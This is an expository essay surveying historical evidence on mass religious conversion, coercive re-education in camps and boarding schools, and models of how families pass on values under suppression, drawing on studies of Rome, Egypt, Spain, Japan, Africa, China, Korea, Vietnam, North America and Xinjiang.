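People's choices matter just as much when they can escape propaganda. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone made almost no difference, because most students did not look for politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang also gave some students a temporary incentive to read foreign news. Those students kept reading it after the incentive ended, learned a good deal that the censors had kept from them, and became more critical of the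 government. They passed on relatively little of what they learned to other students.

Students had kept believing the government's version of events partly because they had never compared it with another. Talgatova suggests that people may not consult other sources because they do not think of official information as biased, which in the model means that they underestimate c. But the students who changed their minds did so within months, which suggests that at least some of the opinions censorship protects depend on continued censorship.

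## When did mass religious conversion take hold?

The students in Beijing who began reading foreign news gave up some official beliefs within months. Some religious conversions, by contrast, have lasted more than a thousand years and outlived every government that promoted them. They are the best evidence that a whole population can change what it holds sacred and keep the change. But the records mostly show what people called themselves, what names they gave their children or whether a village had a church. These records are much better evidence that a religious identity lasted than of how far people's other values changed with it.

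### The growth of Christianity in the Roman Empire

Christianity spread for almost three centuries without help from the state, which at times persecuted it. Emperors began to favour it only after Constantine converted in 312. How much their support added to its spread depends on how fast it was already growing.

The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated this in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 6 million in 300, roughly a tenth of the empire's population. Growth of 40 per cent per decade, or 3.42 per cent a year, connects the two numbers:

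Christians in year t = 1,000 × 1.4^((t − 40) / 10)

*The Growth of Christianity* (2006) quotes the results as 7,530 Christians in the year 100, 217,795 in 200 and 6.3 million in 300. Five more decades at the same rate would bring the total to 33.9 million in 350. Psephizo's *What will revival look like* reports that this would be a majority of the empire's 60 million people.

Under this formula, the church gains 400 members in its first decade and about 2.5 million in the decade after 300. People living at the time would have seen a sudden surge in converts just as Constantine converted, even if Christians were winning over their neighbours at the same rate as before. The rate is also believable, since the Mormon church has grown about as fast, as Ehrman notes in *How Many Christians Were There*.

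However, both of Stark's starting assumptions are guesses, and they determine the rate. According to Ehrman's *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, the rate becomes 56 per cent per decade if the church began with 20 believers and reached 6 million in 312. In *Christian Number and its Implications*, Hopkins (1998) uses Stark's first number but calls it arbitrary. He also warns that "Christian" was a loose category. People who worshipped many gods would try a new one in a crisis, and church leaders may have counted as Christians some people who still took part in pagan sacrifices.

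Thousands of personal names preserved in Egyptian papyri provide independent evidence. *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt* (Depauw and Clarysse, 2014) uses distinctively Christian names to estimate that 20 to 30 per cent of Egyptians were Christian around 313 and a majority around 350.

These estimates allow a rough test of whether growth sped up under Constantine. Growth could not have stayed exponential, since Stark's formula gives more Christians than inhabitants by 370. In a more realistic model, the ratio of Christians to everyone else grows by a fixed percentage, so growth slows as fewer people remain to convert. If that ratio rose by 40 per cent per decade from 313, Egypt's Christian share would have reached between 46 and 60 per cent by 350. The papyri suggest a similar share, so Egypt's conversion can be explained without any acceleration after Constantine.

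In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin similarly concludes that the process of conversion did not change. He fitted a curve of this kind to earlier estimates from Egyptian names before 300, and found that it also predicted the share of Christians among high Roman officials after 330. But emperors chose those officials, so the later data partly reflect whom Christian emperors wanted to promote. Growth could also have followed a smooth curve even if its cause changed. Buddhism in China grew quickly for centuries, then levelled off far short of the whole population. Christianity might have done the same if emperors had not begun to reward it and, later, to ban pagan sacrifice.

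Names are imperfect evidence too. Berkes, a papyrologist, points out in a study of later conversions that Christians often named children after saints whose own names were pagan. In *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt* (2014), David Frankfurter objects that it is unclear what "being Christian" meant in Egypt at the time, or what we can learn about it from a new name. Still, Christianity had clearly become a large movement without the state's help. Imperial support probably mattered most in converting the half of the population that was not yet Christian by 350.

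### Princes who chose for their subjects

In sixteenth-century Germany, the ruler usually decided his territory's religion. Under the principle *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose realm, his religion"), a prince who became Lutheran made his territory Lutheran too. Cantoni reports in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2013) that almost all the territories he studied remained entirely Protestant or entirely Catholic until well into the nineteenth century.

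Princes may have adopted Protestantism for strategic reasons rather than because their subjects wanted it. In *Adopting a New Religion*, Cantoni found that territories closer to Wittenberg, where Martin Luther taught, were more likely to become Protestant. He argues that breaking with the Catholic Church was dangerous, and that a prince was safer doing so if powerful neighbours already had. But Luther's ideas presumably also reached nearby towns first, so people there may have been readier for the change.

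The religious division outlasted the princes. West Germany still had distinct Catholic and Protestant counties when its states began to make religious education optional in the 1970s. This is stronger evidence that conversion took hold than three centuries of uniformity, which could mean only that governments kept pressuring people to conform and dissenters moved away.

Converting their subjects was fairly easy for the princes, because Lutherans kept the Bible, baptism and the parish church. But an imposed faith could last for centuries without people becoming very attached to it, as Catholicism did among the Czechs.

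### A tax on remaining Christian

When Arab armies conquered Egypt in 641, almost everyone there was Christian, and most belonged to the Coptic church. The new rulers imposed an annual poll tax on non-Muslim men and lifted it from anyone who converted to Islam. The authorities accepted conversions automatically but made leaving Islam punishable by death.

This tax gave rulers a choice between money and converts. Suppose that 80 out of 100 men stay Christian under a tax of 1 dinar, but only 40 do under a tax of 1.5 dinars. The lower tax raises 80 dinars and the higher one 60. A ruler who wants revenue will choose the lower tax, but one who wants converts may prefer the higher.

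Saleh and Tirole (2021) argue in *Taxing Identity* that Egypt's rulers gave up tax revenue to gain converts to Islam. Arab tribes settled in some districts, where Arab officials tended to replace Copts as tax collectors. The average poll tax payment there was 27 per cent higher than elsewhere. By about 1200, 14 per cent of villages in these districts had a church or monastery, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. In 1375, villages in these districts paid 21 per cent less total tax per unit of land than others in the same region. If Arab officials had simply been better at collecting money, their districts should have paid more.

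The behaviour of individual caliphs fits this account. Saleh and Tirole classed a caliph as pious if he was not known for drinking alcohol. Pious caliphs were 29 per cent more likely to raise the poll tax and 26 per cent more likely to bring about a wave of conversions. Umar II, famous for his piety, said that "Muhammad was sent as a prophet and not as a tax collector."

Records of individual poll tax payments survive for only 4 of Egypt's 42 districts, and a village without a church may still have had Christians. Saleh and Tirole argue that neither migration nor persuasion explains their results, but the effect of the tax is hard to isolate completely because Arab settlers brought Muslim neighbours and patrons as well as stricter tax collectors.

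Conversion was also slow. The early eighth-century tax registers of Aphrodito, a village in Upper Egypt, do not seem to contain a single taxpayer with an Arabic name, according to Berkes's *Onomastics as Indicators of Conversion to Islam in Egypt*. Berkes thinks most Egyptians were still Christian in the ninth century. Historians disagree about when Muslims became the majority. Broadstreet's *Identity Taxation*, a summary of the tax study, says this had happened by 1200, while the traditional account places a decisive second wave of conversion in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when the Mamluk rulers used repression and forced conversion. Berkes adds that taxation can't be the only cause, since Arab immigration and intermarriage also changed the balance between Christians and Muslims.

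A list from the eighth or ninth century records a Christian convert to Islam called Mina, who took the name ʿĪsā, the Arabic form of Jesus, and became the client of a Muslim named Sulaymān. Becoming a client gave him a place in Arab tribal society. Other documents suggest that acquaintances of some converts kept calling them by their old names. A man who converted to save on tax did not have to believe in Islam, but the law counted his children as Muslims, and neither he nor they could legally leave the religion. The tax could therefore lead to sincere belief in the next generation even if the converts themselves never believed.

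Local attachment to Christianity slowed this process. Coptic legend held that Mary, Joseph and the infant Jesus had visited certain villages during their flight to Egypt. Those villages were more likely than others to still have a church around 1200.

### Forced baptism in Spain and the ban in Japan

Spain's rulers demanded conversion at once. Around 1500 a cardinal ordered the forced baptism of Muslims in Granada, and in February 1502 the crown told all Muslims in Castile to convert or leave. According to European History Online's *Expulsion of the Muslims from Spain*, leaving was hardly an option because children under 14 had to stay and adults could sail only from the ports of Biscay, on the north coast. In Valencia, rebels fighting their landlords forcibly baptised the landlords' Muslim tenants in 1521–22. Theologians disputed whether those baptisms were valid, but by 1526 the crown had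 ordered every remaining Muslim in Spain to convert.

Spaniards called the converts Moriscos. Most of them kept practising Islam in secret, and from 1609 the government expelled their descendants. Historians generally put the number expelled at around 275,000, according to EncycloReader.

The expulsion shows that the government had given up on the Moriscos, but it doesn't show that none had become Christian. Officials expelled people because of their ancestry, and some of them had Christian defenders. *Moriscos, Expulsion of (Spain)* describes how the Count of Oropesa had his Morisco tenants certified as well-behaved Christians, and how the Bishop of Tortosa allowed many families to return. Moriscos also avoided registration and tried to pass as ordinary Spaniards, so the most assimilated are the hardest to count. But one pair of estimates puts their population at 321,000 around 1570 and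 319,000 just before the expulsion. This suggests that few blended in during those forty years, unless births were replacing large numbers who had.

European missionaries made many converts in Japan in the sixteenth century, but the government then banned Christianity for two and a half centuries. When missionaries returned, they could serve only foreigners, and Europeans assumed that repression had wiped out the Japanese church. On 17 March 1865, while Christianity was still illegal, some 15 people from Urakami walked into the new cathedral in Nagasaki and revealed their faith to a French priest, Father Petitjean, according to *The “Discovery of the Hidden Christians” Takes Place*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT). The text also quotes a letter Petitjean wrote the next day, in which he said his doubts vanished when the visitors asked to see the statue of the Virgin.

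Their families had passed on the faith for some ten generations without priests. This is evidence that a conversion can persist without an institution to support it, but it happened only in scattered communities, and the ban had worked in most of the country.

### Missions in the Americas and Africa

In Spanish America, friars baptised Indigenous people in huge numbers within a few decades of the conquest, before most could have learned much doctrine. In the same period, war and epidemics killed much of the population, and the conquerors destroyed the temples. Many villagers continued older rites in a Christian form, for example by honouring a saint where they had once honoured a god. Mexico and Peru remained Catholic after Spanish rule ended, so the conversion lasted, although it is hard to say how much of the old religion survived alongside it.

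The best data come from sub-Saharan Africa, where mass conversion was recent and very fast. In 1900 about 76 per cent of people there followed traditional religions and 9 per cent were Christian. By 2010, about half a century after most colonial governments had left, 13 per cent followed traditional religions and 57 per cent were Christian.

In *Religious Conversion in Colonial Africa*, Nunn (2010) tested whether missions had a lasting effect. He used a map published in 1924 to count the mission stations on each ethnic group's historical land, then linked the counts to a 2005 survey of about 21,000 people in 17 countries. Because people often no longer live where their ancestors did, he could separate the effect of missions their ancestors had encountered from that of missions within 25 kilometres of their present home.

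In Nunn's estimates, one standard deviation more ancestral exposure to missions raised the chance of being Christian about seven times as much as the same increase in exposure to local missions. This suggests that families passed the religion on wherever they moved. Nunn puts the ancestral effect at 32 percentage points and the local effect at 4.6, but the 32 may be a mistake. Nunn's table labels its estimates as logit coefficients, which measure changes in the logarithm of the odds, not percentage points. If that label is right, the ancestral effect would be about 8 points, raising the chance from the sample's average of 58 per cent to about 66 per cent.

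Missionaries may also have settled where people were already likely to convert. Nunn controlled for things that attracted missionaries, such as railways, water and fertile soil. He also checked whether Christianity is more common today among groups whose language had a Bible translation or who had lived near depots that distributed Bibles. It should be if missionaries had simply picked receptive groups, but he found little sign of this, which makes such selection less likely. However, old maps of missions also tend to leave out stations in poorer areas, which probably exaggerates the missions' estimated long-run effects.

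Missions were effective because they offered schooling and health care as well as Bibles. Bibles alone converted few people, as a governor of Sierra Leone complained in 1907. In the 1940s, missionary schools taught 97 per cent of pupils in Ghana and Nigeria. An African family that wanted its children to succeed under colonial rule had a strong reason to deal with the missionaries, whatever it thought of their theology.

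Missions don't fully explain conversion, however. Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Colonial Rule and Religious Change*, compared parts of the same ethnic homelands on opposite sides of colonial borders. The French and Portuguese tended to replace traditional chiefs, while the British governed through them. Near the border, the Christian share of the population was 16.9 percentage points higher on the French or Portuguese side than on the British side, even though mission stations were about equally common on both.

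Galindo-Silva thinks that French and Portuguese rule broke up the social order that the old religions were part of. In groups where hereditary ranks governed marriage and occupation, Christianity offered a way around those ranks once they had weakened. The gap was larger among groups with rigid hereditary classes, which supports this explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covers only 26 homelands. The estimate also falls to 11.2 points after adjusting for geography, and to between 6 and 9 points with another method. The religious data come from a missionary database whose figures are often rough.

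The French and Portuguese were also mainly Catholic, and most of the gap is in non-evangelical Christianity, so perhaps Catholic missions were better at converting people. Galindo-Silva can't rule this out. *Christians in Colonial Africa*, an early draft by Nunn (2009), suggests otherwise, because it found strong effects on conversion for Protestant missions and little for Catholic ones.

### What separated lasting conversions from failures

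Lack of time can't be the main reason Spain failed to convert the Moriscos. Rome and Egypt took centuries to convert, but German territories converted within decades, and much of Africa converted in about as long as Spain had between baptizing the Moriscos and expelling them. East Germany's state atheism got most people to leave the churches within a generation.

The treatment of converts seems more important. An Egyptian who became Muslim stopped paying the poll tax and gained an Arab patron. An African convert could send his children to school. Under Christian emperors, a Roman convert had a better chance of gaining office. In each case, converts could expect better lives for themselves and their children. The Moriscos mainly hoped to avoid punishment, and officials continued to treat them as a separate people after baptism. Morisco families had little reason to raise their children in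 the new faith if they would remain under suspicion anyway.

Punishments can also work. The Egyptian poll tax penalized people for staying Christian, and German princes did not ask for their subjects' consent. Penalties seem more likely to produce lasting conversion when converting reliably ends them.

Removing rival religious institutions has had mixed results. Spain closed the mosques, but parents could still teach Islam at home, and Japan's hidden Christians kept their faith without churches. Egypt's rulers allowed the Coptic church to continue and still converted most of its members, although about 7 per cent of Egyptians were Coptic in the mid-nineteenth century. If Galindo-Silva is right, whether a religion still organises marriage, work and rank matters more than whether it has buildings. Local clergy probably help a religion spread, and Lutheran princes could put a German-speaking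 pastor in every parish. But the Japanese case shows that families can keep a religion going without clergy.

Conversion may also be easier when people can keep much of their old way of life. In 1567 the Spanish crown tried to make the Moriscos of Granada give up Arabic, their traditional dress and their bathhouses as well as Islam, and they revolted the following year. These cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each influence contributed. They are also the famous cases, and the most complete conversions are easy to overlook because the old belief has disappeared.

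Even successful missionaries rarely got exactly the believers they wanted. Hopkins notes that three church writers of the fourth and fifth centuries counted 80, 88 and more than 150 kinds of heretic, and some of these heretics considered themselves the true Christians. When Catholic priests returned to Japan, some hidden Christians joined them, others adopted Buddhism or Shinto, and a third group kept the form of Christianity their families had developed in hiding.

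Sometimes the church changed its standards to match its converts. In the 1570s the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún complained that Indigenous Mexicans were flocking to a shrine of the Virgin Mary at Tepeyac, where their ancestors had worshipped a goddess. They were calling Mary by the goddess's name, and he suspected they were still practising the old religion. In 1754 the pope confirmed the shrine's Virgin, Our Lady of Guadalupe, as the patron of New Spain.

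## What did re-education in camps and boarding schools do to the people held there?

Spain baptised the Moriscos by force but left most of them in their own homes, where they could keep teaching Islam to their children. A government that holds adults in camps or children in boarding schools can decide what they read, whom they talk to and when they eat. If total control of people's surroundings were enough to change their values, re-education in custody should have worked better than anything else states and churches tried.

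### Thought reform in China

The Chinese Communists called their programme "thought reform". They believed that everyone who had grown up in the old society had absorbed its evil ideas, and in 1942 Mao Zedong compared the party to a doctor who attacks a disease to save the patient. During the civil war the party had recruited many captured enemy soldiers. The American psychologist Edgar Schein reports in *Brainwashing* (1960) that it won many genuine converts among them by treating them leniently. After taking power in 1949, the party set up study groups of ten to twelve people in villages, schools, factories and jails. Members wrote autobiographies, criticised themselves and one another, and argued until everyone supported the official line.

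Prisons used the most intense version, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with people who had left China. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) interviewed 25 Westerners whom China had imprisoned and then expelled, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had fled, in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He often met the Westerners within days of their release. For *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) interviewed 15 people chosen because they had experienced the full force of the prison programme.

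The two studies describe much the same process. The authorities arrested a foreigner, usually on flimsy evidence of spying, and treated his guilt as settled. They stopped his letters and put him in a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. These cellmates criticised and humiliated him day and night for refusing to confess, but nobody told him what his crime was. Many prisoners also went without sleep or spent long periods in chains.

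A French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent confessed to acts of espionage he had invented, but his captors rejected the confession. After two months they took off his chains, became friendly and showed him what sort of confession they wanted. On Christmas Day, the judge called another prisoner, a priest, to a sunlit room, gave him cigarettes and tea, and sympathized with him over how badly he had been treated. The judge promised to close his case if he made a really good confession. Prisoners were so relieved by this kindness that they became keen to help.

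The prisoner then had to go back over his real past from "the people's standpoint". If he had once mentioned to a friend that Communist troops were approaching, he learned to see this as passing on military intelligence. He might rewrite his confession half a dozen times before the authorities accepted it, tried him and expelled him from China.

All 25 of these Westerners confessed, but three or four years after their release, Lifton counted only one true convert to communism among them, a Jesuit. He knew of only one or two more among scores of other former prisoners. Most had become much more hostile to communism than before their arrest.

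A few Americans arrived in Hong Kong sincerely insisting that they had been spies and had deserved their punishment. According to Schein, several of them later wondered how they could have believed it. Others wavered, and several kept believing in their guilt and in the ethical principles they had learned in prison. Schein thought new attitudes lasted only if they fitted the person's other values and had support from people at home. Most of these prisoners had no such support once they crossed the border.

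Prison also changed them in ways that had little to do with communism. Years later they still felt fear and guilt, but many also said the ordeal had made them stronger and more sensitive to other people.

Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process, and most others met only a superficial version. Thought reform was mainly for the Chinese, and Lifton believed it worked much better on them because it appealed to their patriotism and they had to go on living in the new society. He thought that perhaps a majority of Chinese aged 15 to 22 were zealous converts in the early years, while most intellectuals adapted without being fully convinced. These are guesses, based largely on what refugees remembered of the people around them.

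Premier Zhou Enlai cited government data on 141 teachers in higher education, in which the share of "progressive elements" had risen from 18 to 41 per cent in six years. The party unintentionally tested these figures in 1957, when it pressed intellectuals to criticise its work during the Hundred Flowers campaign. After long hesitation, they did so with such anger that they stunned its leaders. They attacked the party's privileges, its control of the newspapers and thought reform itself, which one senior official called "disgusting". The party allowed the criticism for about a month, then denounced the critics as "rightists".

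The views of people who chose to speak out don't show how many others agreed with them. But years of group criticism were supposed to have exposed hidden doubts, and these critics, some of them party members, had evidently kept their doubts.

### American prisoners in the Korean War

Chinese forces used a milder version of thought reform on the prisoners they took in the Korean War of 1950–53. According to the website Korean War Educator, 7,140 Americans were captured and 4,418 came home. Most of the rest died, many of them in the first winter, when there was too little food, shelter and medicine.

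The Chinese greeted new prisoners as friends who had been tricked into fighting, then tried to break up the groups they belonged to. They separated officers from their men, planted informers, banned religious services and withheld most letters. Prisoners who cooperated got more food, cigarettes and freedom of movement. Daily lectures were compulsory, but Americans often found them laughable. Schein mentions a lecturer who told them that very few people in America owned cars.

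Estimates of how many prisoners collaborated range from 10 to 70 per cent, depending on which acts count, since signing a peace petition is very different from informing on a friend. *Barbed Wire Command* reports the strictest count, by a committee of the Secretary of Defense, which found that only 192 of 4,428 returned prisoners, or 1 in 23, could be charged with serious misconduct. For comparison, the committee remarked that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had records of alleged misconduct for about 1 in 15 Americans.

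Julius Segal, who led a study for the army, examined the records of 3,323 returned soldiers. He classed 15 per cent as collaborators, 5 per cent as resisters and the rest as neither. More than three-quarters of the collaborators had faced little or no physical abuse or threat of it, but 92 per cent had responded to promises of reward, compared with about 10 per cent of the resisters. This suggests that much of the collaboration was in exchange for food and comfort. It doesn't prove that threats were useless, because the guards saved their worst treatment for men who had already refused.

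Schein found virtually no ideological conversion, whatever the true rate of collaboration. Schein and colleagues judged the social control effective but the indoctrination not very effective. The prisoners mostly did what they had to do to survive, and they often misjudged how their actions would look at home because they couldn't trust one another enough to talk it over.

The obvious counterexample is the 21 Americans who refused to go home. At first there were 23, but two changed their minds during a 90-day waiting period, and American courts martial sentenced them to prison. The others crossed into China in February 1954, along with one Briton. Some studied, and others worked in factories or on farms.

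Most of the 21 later left China. Three who had been sent to a collective farm were back in the United States by July 1955, and at least 15 had returned there to live by the end of 1966. One died in China within months, and a few settled in Europe. James Veneris remained a committed communist, took part in Mao's later campaigns and was buried in China.

A prisoner's decision to stay or go home did not always show whether he believed in communism. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he stayed in China because of racial discrimination in the United States. He also risked prosecution if he returned, because he had lectured other prisoners on communism. During the Vietnam War he made broadcasts urging Black American soldiers not to fight. He returned in 1966, as China grew more hostile to foreigners. Another returnee, Richard Gordon, reportedly still supported communism after going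 home.

Far more prisoners held by the United Nations refused to go home. Chang reports in *The Hijacked War* that about two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan, which the anti-communist Nationalists controlled, though only two of these men were Taiwanese. Refusals were hundreds of times more common in the United Nations camps than in the Chinese ones, but they don't prove that the camps changed prisoners' minds. Many of these men had fought for the Nationalists before joining the Communist army, and Chang questions how free their choice was.

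### How "brainwashing" outgrew the evidence

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to English readers in 1950, as a translation of a colloquial Chinese phrase for thought reform. The word became famous because of prisoners held in the Korean War. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare. *On ‘modified human agents’* describes how the press attributed such events to sophisticated mental coercion based on the work of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist known for his experiments on dogs.

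People soon used "brainwashing" for almost anything. One prominent American came back from Moscow complaining that the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth, and segregationists said that the left had brainwashed supporters of racial equality. Lifton objected that the word now suggested an irresistible, almost magical way of controlling the mind. A US government study's lead author made the same complaint at a 1957 panel, recorded in WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*. Schein found the link to Pavlov very doubtful and concluded that the Chinese methods were neither new nor irresistible.

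*Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* reports that expert objections barely influenced the popular idea of brainwashing, as the experts themselves admitted. The public had heard prisoners' confessions and propaganda broadcasts and took them as evidence of conversion. Most of the evidence that the prisoners had not converted came out later, in interviews that got much less attention.

The popular idea also made it easy to overlook how much the methods did achieve. Captors got educated people to sign false confessions, denounce friends and, in a few cases, sincerely believe in their own guilt for months. These effects were serious, even if they seldom lasted after the prisoners returned home.

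### Vietnam's camps after 1975

After communist North Vietnam defeated the South in 1975, it ordered the South's officers and officials to report for re-education. It told many of them to bring supplies for a month or less, then held them for years, in some cases until the early 1990s. Estimates of the number held for long periods vary widely but are often in the hundreds of thousands. Prisoners did hard labour on poor rations, sat through lectures on the crimes of the Americans and the old government, and wrote confessions over and over.

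Few prisoners in Vietnam's re-education camps seem to have been won over. After a 1989 agreement with Vietnam, the United States began admitting people who had spent at least three years in the camps, and more than 100,000 former prisoners and relatives moved there. They are not a fair sample, because any converts had less reason to apply. Vietnam also kept former prisoners and their children out of good jobs, which gave them a reason to leave whatever they believed. But the camps did remove the South's old elite from public life while the new government took control, which didn't require changing the prisoners' beliefs.

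### Boarding schools for Indigenous children

Canada and the United States tried to change people as children, when they should have been much easier to influence. From the nineteenth century both governments sent Indigenous children to boarding schools, many of them run by churches, to turn them into English-speaking Christians (or French-speaking ones in parts of Canada). Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the best-known American school, described the aim in 1892 as "kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Part of the plan was to stop parents from passing on their culture. In 1883 Canada's prime minister, John A. Macdonald, argued that children who went to school near home would remain under the influence of their parents, whom he called savages.

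Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported in 2015 that at least 150,000 Indigenous children had passed through the country's residential schools, the last of which closed in the 1990s. The US Department of the Interior's inquiry, completed in 2024, identified 417 federal boarding schools for Native American children that operated between 1819 and 1969. Both inquiries describe schools that cut children's hair, gave them new names, made them work and punished them for speaking their own languages. Many children suffered physical or sexual abuse. The Canadian commission counted about 3,200 deaths and the American inquiry at least 973, and both concluded the true number was higher.

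The Canadian commission heard from more than 6,500 witnesses and called the policy "cultural genocide". Many former pupils said they had come home unable to talk to their grandparents and, after a childhood in an institution, hadn't known how to be parents. Witnesses who come forward are not a random sample, but the governments' records show that separating families and suppressing languages were official policy.

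Statistical studies have found similar effects. Donna Feir's *The Long-Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (2016) found that attending a Canadian residential school made people less likely to speak an Indigenous language at home or take part in traditional activities, but on average more likely to finish high school and have a job. Matthew Gregg's *The Long-Term Effects of American Indian Boarding Schools* (2018) found that American reservations that had sent a larger share of their pupils to distant boarding schools in the early twentieth century now have more people who speak only English, but also higher incomes and more high-school graduates.

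The economic results don't show that children had to be taken from their families. Many had no decent school near home, so the comparison is often between a bad school and hardly any schooling. Surveys also can't include pupils who died. *The Intergenerational Effects of Indian Residential Schools* (Bombay, Matheson and Anisman, 2014), a review of earlier research, found that the children of former pupils reported more psychological distress than other Indigenous people. Poverty and discrimination probably explain part of that difference, but the schools may have contributed to the poverty too.

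Assimilation was incomplete by the governments' own standard. Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran Canada's Indian Affairs department, said in 1920 that he wanted to continue until every Indian had been absorbed into the general population. Instead, many pupils went back to their reserves, and the others had little chance of being absorbed because employers turned down Indigenous applicants. Former pupils still saw themselves as Indigenous, and their lawsuits led to the Canadian commission. Christianity did spread, and many Indigenous people are still Christian, but missionaries had been converting their ancestors long before most of the schools opened.

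The schools were much better at stopping children from learning their families' way of life than at instilling the values meant to replace it. A child who is beaten for speaking Cree may never teach it to her own children, even if she doesn't admire the people who beat her, and within two generations a family can lose the language for good.

### Xinjiang since 2017

China's government has run the largest recent re-education programme, in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Most of the people it held were Uyghurs or members of other mainly Muslim minorities. No independent body has been able to count them, but outside researchers commonly estimate that a million or more passed through the camps from 2017.

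The Chinese government says the camps were "vocational education and training centres", set up to prevent terrorism after a series of deadly attacks. In a 2019 policy paper, it said they taught Mandarin, law, job skills and "deradicalisation" to people who had committed minor offences or come under extremist influence, and that trainees could go home regularly. Officials announced in December 2019 that all trainees had "graduated". The government says there has been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since the end of 2016 and credits its programme.

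The UN human rights office examined these claims in an assessment published in August 2022. It studied official documents and satellite images, and interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in the facilities. Former detainees said they had not gone by choice and could not leave. Two-thirds of the 26 described treatment that the office considered torture or other ill-treatment. They had to study party teachings and sing patriotic songs, and they could not pray or speak their own language. The office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations, which might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment, saying it relied on lies invented by hostile forces.

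Many camps have since closed or become ordinary prisons. Human Rights Watch found in 2022 that, by official figures, prosecutors in Xinjiang had charged more than 540,000 people since 2017, including people accused of ordinary crimes. The government also moves large numbers of rural people into jobs it assigns. It calls this a way out of poverty, but in January 2026 independent UN experts said they were deeply concerned about continuing reports of forced labour among Uyghurs and other minorities.

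Nobody knows how far the programme has changed what people in Xinjiang believe, because no free survey is possible while an honest answer might send someone to prison. Former detainees abroad can speak more openly, but many have relatives in Xinjiang to protect, and people who managed to leave may differ from those who stayed. Emptier mosques and fluent patriotic speeches show only that people are complying. The absence of attacks doesn't show that beliefs have changed either, because close surveillance and mass imprisonment could prevent attacks on their own.

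The programme's effect on children may matter more than its effect on detainees. The researcher Adrian Zenz found in government statistics that the number of boarding pupils in Xinjiang rose from about 500,000 in 2017 to 880,000 in 2019. The government says that boarding helps families in remote areas. In 2023 UN experts warned that the schools teach almost entirely in Mandarin and separate Uyghur children from their families and language. If these pupils raise their own children in Mandarin, as many former pupils in Canada did in English, the Uyghur language could disappear from their homes, whatever they privately think of the party.

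## How did people resist, and when did suppression strengthen what it attacked?

Canada and China put children in boarding schools partly because parents also teach values, often ones the government considers wrong. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches (2020), in *Dictators and Their Subjects*, call this rivalry "competing socialization". A regime teaches through schools and the media, but people also learn from family, friends, churches, unions and other organisations. These influences can support one another or conflict.

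People who hear the same doctrine everywhere will probably internalise it, but those who hear it contradicted may lose interest in politics or embrace the opposite doctrine. Trying to suppress a belief or identity can also make it stronger.

Neundorf and Pop-Eleches review several findings on where communist teaching had less lasting effect. It influenced religious people less than others who lived under communism. It also influenced women less than men. Women's higher church attendance may explain this difference, but their lower rates of employment, party membership and army service do not. Villagers were less affected in countries where the state had collectivised little of the farmland. Communist teaching also left more support for the welfare state than for equality between men and women, perhaps because churches and families opposed such equality while hardly anyone opposed the welfare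 state.

These are correlations, and religious people had reason to dislike communism whatever their priest said, because communist governments treated them badly. But the finding about welfare matches what Soviet emigrants told American interviewers, and it suggests that a doctrine's success depends a lot on who argues against it.

Foreign media also compete with official messages, but their influence is often weak. Most East Germans could watch West German television for decades without rebelling, and the students in Beijing mostly ignored the uncensored internet until researchers gave them a reason to read it. Adults can ignore foreign media more easily than small children can ignore what their grandmothers tell them.

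### How much a family can do alone

Economists have a simple model of how families pass on values. In Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, parents pass their own value to a child with probability d. If they fail, the child copies someone picked at random from the surroundings, where a share q of people hold the parents' value. The share of children who end up with that value is

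d + (1 − d) × q

If parents succeed in passing on a value half the time (d = 0.5) and 40 per cent of the people around them share it (q = 0.4), 70 per cent of their children will hold it.

If the state controls the surroundings so completely that no teacher, neighbour or newspaper expresses the old value, q is zero, and each generation multiplies the share of families who hold the value by d. After three generations, 51 per cent still hold it if d is 0.8, but fewer than 3 per cent do if d is 0.3. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured d for a persecuted religion. But the share falls every generation if d is below 1, so the state can be patient. Some of Japan's hidden Christians kept their faith for ten generations. For even a tenth of families to do that with q at zero, d would have to be about 0.8, but those Christians had neighbours who shared their secret, so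 their q was above zero.

Parents don't have to accept a fixed d, however. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents love their children but judge the children's choices by their own values. A devout mother wants her son to do well, but she would be sorry if he had to give up his faith to do it. Parents therefore put time and money into passing on their values, and they put in more when they can't rely on the neighbours to help. A simple version appears in a survey of this research, Bisin and Verdier (2010), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*:

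d = (1 − q) × v

Here v measures how much parents care that their child shares their value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, parents in a small minority try harder to pass on their value than parents in a large majority, so neither group disappears. Taken literally, the formula also implies that two groups whose parents care equally will end up the same size, so it's more useful for showing the direction of a change than for forecasting.

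In the formula, suppressing a language can strengthen it in committed families and weaken it in others. If 30 per cent of the people a child meets speak the family's language and the state cuts this to 10 per cent, parents in both kinds of family try harder. In committed families (v = 0.9), the parents' chance of passing on the language by themselves (d) rises from 0.63 to 0.81, and the share of children who keep it rises from 74 to 83 per cent. In less committed families (v = 0.4), d rises only from 0.28 to 0.36, and the share who keep the language falls from 50 to 42 per cent. The extra effort more than makes up for the loss only where parents were already succeeding by themselves more than half the time.

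A state can also target v. If a Christian upbringing keeps a child out of university, parents who care about both religion and education will put less effort into passing on their faith, as many did in East Germany.

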